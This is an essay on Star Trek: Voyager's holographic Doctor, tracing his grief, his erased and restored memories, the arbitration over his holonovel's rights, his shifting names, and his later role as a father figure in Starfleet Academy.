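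How much this shows about the Doctor's feelings depends on what else could have produced it. Freya talks about fear, loneliness and love more fluently than the Doctor ever does, yet most viewers don't believe she feels any of it, because they know somebody wrote her lines to have that effect. In the story, somebody also wrote the Doctor's program. If moving words at a deathbed proved feeling, Freya would have a stronger claim to it than the Doctor.

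Tracing the Doctor's grief to his programming wouldn't show that he doesn't feel it. Human grief has causes in the brain, and nobody thinks that makes it less painful. But people who see another person weep can reason from their own experience, since they have the same sort of brain and know how weeping feels, whereas they can judge the Doctor only by his behaviour.

Green's alternative explanation is more specific and so easier to test. If the Doctor were only showing the compassion that a physician's program owes to patients, that would explain why he holds a dying woman's hand and speaks kindly to her. But it would not obviously explain why he later, with no patient to treat, gives up a name he had taken weeks to find and says that the memory hurts. According to Memory Alpha, an engineer named Reginald Barclay tested the EMH's interpersonal skills before Starfleet put it into service,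 and the requirements probably did not include mourning a character in someone else's game. The program could learn, however, and it may have picked up from the crew how people behave after a death, as children do before they understand what they have lost.

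## How later stories took up the same questions

### "Lifesigns": love with a patient

The Doctor falls in love again in "Lifesigns", a second-season episode from February 1996, ten months after "Heroes and Demons". This time he falls for a living woman, Danara Pel, a physician whom Voyager rescues. She is dying of the Phage, a disease that is slowly destroying her species, the Vidiians. The Doctor moves her mind into the ship's computer and builds her a healthy holographic body so she can talk to him while he works on a treatment. He eventually tells her how he feels. Pel returns to her damaged body because her patients need her, but the two have some time together while Voyager takes her to a Vidiian colony.

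For a while, the ship has two holographic doctors, and the crew treats Pel as a person throughout. Her mind grew in a brain, while a programmer wrote the Doctor's.

Unlike Freya, Pel knows what the Doctor is, is free to turn him down, and will remember him. But the romance doesn't fully answer Green's doubt about whether the Doctor's attachments go deeper than programmed compassion for patients, because Pel is his patient, and a good medical program would make him care about her. It's much harder to see why it would make him court her, since human medical ethics forbids that.

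In "Lifesigns", Pel names the Doctor Shmullus, but he doesn't keep that name either. The episode pairs a romance with a new name, as "Heroes and Demons" did, but its plot doesn't depend on the earlier episode's events. StarTrek.com's *The Doctor's Exceptional Accomplishments* credits "Lifesigns" with preparing the way for his later romances and omits the *Beowulf* mission from its list.

In "Future's End", from November 1996, the Doctor acquires a mobile emitter, a small twenty-ninth-century projector that he wears on his sleeve and that lets him go anywhere the crew can. Picardo told Braga the emitter was a bad idea because a Doctor who could leave sickbay would be like anybody else, but he later admitted he had been wrong.

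### "Latent Image": a memory taken and given back

In "Latent Image", first shown on 20 January 1999, the Doctor finds signs that Harry Kim had an operation only the Doctor could have performed, but he can't remember it. He discovers that Janeway had part of his memory erased eighteen months earlier. Kim and a junior officer, Ahni Jetal, had been dying of synaptic shock. They had equal chances of survival, and the Doctor had time to save only one. He chose Kim, and Jetal died. He went over the decision so obsessively that he could no longer work, and Voyager had no other physician. The crew members who knew about Jetal then hid her existence from him.

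*Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, by Grech, Scerri and Zammit, quotes Janeway explaining this in engineering terms, as a "feedback loop" between the Doctor's ethical and cognitive subroutines. When the Doctor learns the truth, he breaks down again and talks about guilt: "I chose my friend? That's not in my programming!"

Both descriptions may be correct, since a human being who can't stop thinking about a death is also caught in a loop. But they point to different treatments, because an engineer can delete a corrupted file, while deleting someone's guilt takes away part of that person's past. The Doctor did nothing medically wrong, since the patients had equal chances and either choice was defensible. He blames himself for choosing out of friendship. To do that, he has to ask why he acted and accept the answer as his own, which is better evidence of self-understanding than anything in "Heroes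 and Demons".

Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to decide who deserves praise or blame, and he thought people were responsible for actions they could recognise as their own. Janeway's cure was drastic by that standard, because the Doctor who treated patients for the next eighteen months couldn't regret Jetal's death or even defend his decision. Harrisson's comparison with *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* was a little unfair to the Doctor after Freya's death, but it fits here, except that the film's lovers choose to forget.

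Janeway is slow to see any of this and likens the Doctor to a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's meals. *Latent Image* (2021), an entry in DeCandido's rewatch column, points out that she hadn't treated him that way since the second season, and credits Seven of Nine with changing her mind. Seven, whom the cybernetic Borg took as a child, is part machine herself and asks whether Janeway will one day abandon her too.

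Janeway then tells Torres, "We gave him a soul," and asks whether they have the right to take it away. Torres replies that they gave him personality subroutines, which she would hardly call a soul. Janeway can't refute her, but she restores the Doctor's memories anyway and has crew members sit with him around the clock. Two weeks later, after sixteen hours at his side, Janeway has a fever. He notices, sends her off to rest and goes on reading the book she has left him, Dante's *La Vita Nuova*.

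Janeway treats him most fully as a person here, at some risk to the ship, since her only physician may never recover. But his legal position hasn't changed. She ordered the erasure and then reversed it, and nothing would prevent her from ordering another.

She doesn't extend the same courtesy to other holograms, either. A year later, in "Fair Haven", she takes a liking to Michael Sullivan, a publican in a holodeck village, so she improves his education, adjusts his height and deletes his wife. In a June 2026 essay on Star Trek's holograms, the Jungian counsellor Vermeesch quotes the Doctor's advice to her. The Doctor suggests that whether Sullivan is real isn't the only question, and that next time she should let him snore instead of editing the snoring out. He had treated Freya and Unferth with similar consideration.

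Scholars disagree about whether the series establishes that the Doctor is conscious. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2016), an article in *The New York Review of Science Fiction*, describes him as strong AI, a program that has a mind, and says that the series presents him as fully conscious. Grech and colleagues find empathy and an understanding of consequences in his behaviour, but argue that viewers never learn for certain whether he thinks or only imitates thinking. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce thought. If Searle is right, the Doctor's remorse on screen cannot prove that he thinks. Grech and colleagues' reading is safer, because the episode's only answer to Torres's objection is Janeway's decision to act as though it were wrong.

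"Latent Image" and "Heroes and Demons" both deal with the Doctor's right to a painful memory, but "Latent Image" doesn't continue the earlier story. According to the m0vie blog, the writers could easily have written "Latent Image" about Data, the android in *The Next Generation*.

### "Author, Author": an artist but not yet a person

The Doctor's legal status finally comes before an official in "Author, Author", first shown on 18 April 2001. By then Voyager can speak to Earth for a few minutes a day, and the Doctor uses his turn to call a publisher, Ardon Broht. He has written a holonovel, *Photons Be Free*, in which the player becomes a holographic doctor on the starship Vortex. The Vortex's crew look much like Voyager's and behave cruelly. Their captain shoots a badly injured patient so that the doctor will treat an officer with a mild concussion. The player also has to carry a mobile emitter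 the size of a large backpack, which the Doctor calls "a constant reminder that you're different from everyone else".

The Doctor's friends are hurt, but he says the book is really about the other holograms of his model, the Mark I, which Starfleet has put to work scrubbing and mining. Paris replaces the story with one about a sleazy, balding hologram to show the Doctor how it feels, and the Doctor agrees to revise. But Broht has already released the first draft and refuses to withdraw it, saying that holograms have no rights under Federation law.

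Janeway's officers consider claiming that the story reveals classified information, or suing for defamation. She instead seeks the same rights for the Doctor that a flesh-and-blood author would have, and a Federation arbitrator hears the case over the long-distance link. Broht compares the Doctor to a replicator, as Janeway herself once did. Tuvok, the Doctor's advocate, answers that he has never met a replicator that could compose music, paint landscapes or perform microsurgery. According to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, the crew testify to the Doctor's creativity, ambition, friendship and fallibility. DeCandido's examples include the social lessons the Doctor gave Seven and the time he disobeyed Janeway to help a group of escaped holograms. Citing his disobedience is clever, since an owner would normally count it as a defect.

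Tuvok also relies on the Twelfth Guarantee, a Federation law that defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. That definition requires the Doctor to be a person, and the arbitrator declines to go that far. But he says the Doctor is no ordinary hologram and, as the m0vie blog quotes him, he is "willing to extend the legal definition of artist" to cover him. He orders Broht to recall every copy.

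The arbitrator therefore left the question of personhood open. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* (2019) reads his decision as closer to a denial of personhood, and objects that calling the Doctor an artist doesn't matter if only persons can hold copyright. But the arbitrator seems to have dealt with that by changing the definition of an artist to include the Doctor whether or not he is a person. The complaint that he gave no test for later cases is fairer, because his ruling doesn't make clear whether it covers another hologram, or whether the Doctor may refuse an order or keep someone from switching him off.

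Real law also grants rights piecemeal. In the United States a company can be the legal author of what its employees write, which doesn't imply that the company has feelings. Computer programs have not gained the same status. Lauren Busser's *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (2020) cites the US Copyright Office's 2019 guidance, which excludes works that a machine produces without enough human involvement. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that an author must be human, in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler over a picture his system had made. *Authorship Nonsense* (2026), an article in the *Journal of the Copyright Society*, describes how much attention the question of who or what can be an author has drawn lately. Thaler was asking on his machine's behalf, though, while the Doctor wants control of his book for his own reasons, chiefly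 to protect his friends.

The hearing resembles "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation* in which a judge decides that Data isn't Starfleet's property. DeCandido finds it maddening that Tuvok never mentions this precedent, which he says established that Data was sentient. That overstates the ruling. The judge said she didn't know whether Data had a soul, or whether she did, and gave him the freedom to explore the question. The ruling would still have helped Tuvok, because it showed that a court could protect an artificial being without first deciding what that being was.

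The m0vie blog argues that the second evasion is much bleaker than the first, because twelve years have passed and the Federation now has a workforce of holograms. In the last scene, four months later, the ruling has done nothing for the Mark I holograms in a mining facility, where one recommends *Photons Be Free* to another. DeCandido calls the mining idea idiotic for a civilisation with such advanced machines, and it does make little practical sense. But if the Doctor developed because the crew left him running, the holographic miners may be developing too.

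Of the four stories, this one draws most directly on the first season, because the Doctor's novel exaggerates how the crew treated him then. It does not draw directly on "Heroes and Demons". Braga, who had been at the dinner where Shankar proposed the Viking story, got the idea from Picardo's plan to publish a book in the Doctor's voice. The two episodes still make a good pair, because the Doctor plays the hero of somebody else's holonovel in "Heroes and Demons" and here writes his own, which makes human players take the part of the hologram. The scholar David Greven, whom the m0vie blog quotes, sees this as a radical act. The blog replies that the episode soon has the Doctor apologising. When Janeway asks whether he feels oppressed, he says, "Of course not."

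### From Schweitzer to Joe

By this time the series had almost dropped the Doctor's search for a name. After giving up Schweitzer, he went through Shmullus, Kenneth, Jones and Van Gogh, among others, but none lasted. His friends called him "Doctor" or "Doc", and he answered without complaint.

The series finale, "Endgame", first shown in May 2001, opens in a future in which Voyager took 23 years to get home. The Doctor has married a human woman named Lana and calls himself Joe, after her grandfather. Paris can't believe it took him 33 years to choose that name, which was also the name of Picardo's father. Janeway travels back in time and brings the ship home early, so this future never happens. In the later series *Prodigy* and *Starfleet Academy*, the character goes by "the Doctor" again.

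One explanation is that the writers liked the joke and never resolved it. The producers' indecision over the name Zimmerman supports this, as does the choice of "Joe", which is plainly a punchline.

A kinder explanation is that he stopped needing a name. In 1995 he wanted one partly because the crew treated him as equipment, and by 2001 they were defending his rights before an arbitrator. "Doctor" had also gone from describing his job to meaning him in particular, as "Mum" means one woman to her children.

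However, the series never shows him reaching this conclusion. He has a clear reason for refusing Schweitzer, but the later names mostly just disappear. "Endgame" also counts against the idea, because the Doctor of that future evidently did want a name. He took it from his wife's family, much as he had accepted Shmullus from Pel and come to value Schweitzer because of Freya. A name seems to matter to him when he loves someone. The joke better explains what the writers did, but not why the Doctor seems so comfortable without a name in the later scripts.

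### A daughter in the thirty-second century

*Starfleet Academy*, which began in January 2026, takes place about 800 years after *Voyager*. The Doctor teaches at the academy and serves as chief medical officer of its training ship, the Athena. Michigan Public (2026) gives his age as 900, while most other accounts say 800. Before the series began, Picardo described him as courteous and professional but uninterested in making friends. He added that one student was "bound and determined to break that", as quoted by the fan site Redshirts Always Die.

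The student is SAM, a photonic cadet from the planet Kasq. Her makers, also photonic, created her as a seventeen-year-old and sent her to find out whether their people could safely deal with organic ones. SAM is short for Series Acclimation Mil. Like the Doctor, she began with a product label, but hers can be used as a name.

In "The Life of the Stars", first shown on 26 February 2026, SAM begins to break down after a traumatic experience. Because she never had a childhood, she hasn't learned to cope with suffering. The remedy is to re-create her as an infant and let her grow up with a parent. Nerdist's *Starfleet Academy Gives Voyager's Doctor New Role* reports that the Doctor at first refuses. SAM reminds him of Belle, his dead holographic daughter, whose memory he has carried for 800 years. SlashFilm's *Starfleet Academy Answers The Question Everyone Has About Robert Picardo's Doctor*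 quotes him telling the academy's chancellor, Nahla Ake, that he can "bear my infinity" only by not loving anyone. He then volunteers, and spends seventeen years on Kasq raising SAM. CinemaBlend's *How Star Trek: Starfleet Academy Healed The Doctor's Centuries-Old Trauma* explains that only two weeks pass elsewhere.

Belle comes from "Real Life", a 1997 episode of *Voyager* in which the Doctor creates a holographic family. The showrunner, Noga Landau, told Inverse that the team built SAM's story on that episode and pitched it to Picardo as becoming a father "for real this time". In the episode, the Doctor switches the program off while his daughter Belle is dying, and Paris persuades him to go back and stay with her. Landau summarized it differently, saying that the Doctor shuts the family down after his daughter's death and swears never to do it again. The new series therefore continues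 "Real Life" rather than Freya's story, but as in "Heroes and Demons", a hologram's death still hurts the Doctor long after the program has ended.

In "Latent Image", Janeway removed a memory that the Doctor couldn't bear. He does nearly the opposite for SAM, giving her seventeen more years of memories so that she can bear the ones she has. According to Reactor, the new SAM keeps what the earlier one remembered. On Locke's account this makes her the same person, unlike a restarted Freya. The result is still odd, since the person who now remembers her life as a cadet grew up after it.

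Vermeesch writes that the Federation of this period recognises photonic beings as sentient and gives them the same rights as organic ones. This goes far beyond the arbitrator's ruling and settles the legal question, so *Starfleet Academy* can be about how a photonic person grows up.

Vermeesch concludes more broadly that personhood develops within relationships and is never a fixed property. SAM becomes able to live as a person because someone raises her, and the Doctor grew because Kes took his feelings seriously. Vermeesch compares this with chatbots, citing a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues in which first-semester students felt less lonely after messaging another student daily than after messaging a supportive chatbot. One suggested reason is that attention means more from a busy person than from a program that is always available.

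The Doctor's long reluctance to love SAM fits that last point well. Caring for her requires some sacrifice, and he could have withheld that care. But as an account of personhood, the theory does not distinguish between how others treat someone and what that individual understands. Kes's attention probably helped the Doctor develop, but he was complaining about the crew's manners before she took his side.

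The Doctor's story isn't finished. Joest (2026), in *Star Trek's Robert Picardo Has Me In My Feelings*, reported that Picardo was working on the second season in June 2026. At the Toronto premiere of the first season, Picardo had talked to The TV Watercooler about how 800 years of digital memory had changed the character.
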